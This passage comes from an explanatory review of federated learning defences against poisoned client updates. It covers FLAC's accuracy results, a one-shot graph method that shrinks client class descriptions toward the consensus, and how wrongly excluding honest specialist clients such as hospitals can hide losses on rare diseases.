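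FLAC's accuracy under attack varied widely. On one set of time series it reached 84.3 per cent, slightly better than training without an attack. On another it reached only 56.7 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent for training without an attack. Missed attackers and excluded honest clients could both have contributed to that loss. On a set of heartbeat recordings, FLAC reached 88.0 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent without an attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the step that shortens updates had removed honest clients' contributions. Accuracy rose to 92.4 per cent when they left out this step, which supports their explanation.

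### Correcting unreliable contributions

A server can also adjust a client's contribution instead of rejecting it. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking One-Shot Federated Graph Learning*, do this for clients whose own data are graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another. Each client sends an average description of every class it holds and the number of examples behind it. The server moves each description towards the average of the other clients' descriptions by a fraction

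$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1+\gamma n}$$

where n is the number of examples and γ is a setting. If γ is 0.1, a description from ten examples moves halfway to the others, while one from 90 examples moves only a tenth of the way. A specialist with plenty of data therefore keeps most of its influence, however unusual its data are.

Zheng and Chen found that giving similar clients more weight in that average did not consistently improve on treating all clients equally. Similarity may therefore be a poor guide to whose data are useful, even when every client is honest. The paper's main experiments include noisy data but no malicious clients, so they do not test a defence against poisoning. An attacker could also defeat the correction by claiming to have far more examples than it does.

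### What exclusion costs

A wrongly excluded hospital still pays for training and sends its updates, but the model learns nothing from its patients. This loss can be hard to see in overall accuracy. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a rare disease that only two hospitals treat. With every hospital included, the model correctly diagnoses 16 of those 20 and 900 of the other 980. If the server excludes those two hospitals, the model still gets the 900 right but none of the 20. Overall accuracy falls only from 91.6 to 90.0 per cent, while accuracy on the rare disease falls from 80 per cent to zero.

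The average false positive rate can also be misleading, because it does not show whether the same honest clients are excluded each round. In FedGraph's tests with one attacker, a rate of 11.6 per cent among nine honest clients means that about one was wrongly excluded per round. If a different client is excluded each time, each one misses about one round in nine, which probably does little harm. If the same client is excluded every time, the model never learns from that client. Chen and colleagues do not report which honest clients FedGraph excluded.

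Repeated exclusion is more likely when the cause is unusual data, because the data do not change between rounds. Exclusion may even reinforce itself, because the specialist's updates will keep standing out as long as the model performs badly on its patients. The specialist may eventually leave the federation, since a model that fails on its patients is of little use to it.

The published results for FedGraph, FedDLAD, BoBa and FLAC do not include accuracy on the excluded clients' own data. This would be easy to measure in a simulation, where the researchers know which clients are honest and what data each one holds. They could count how often the server excludes each honest client and compare the model's accuracy on that client's data with and without the defence.
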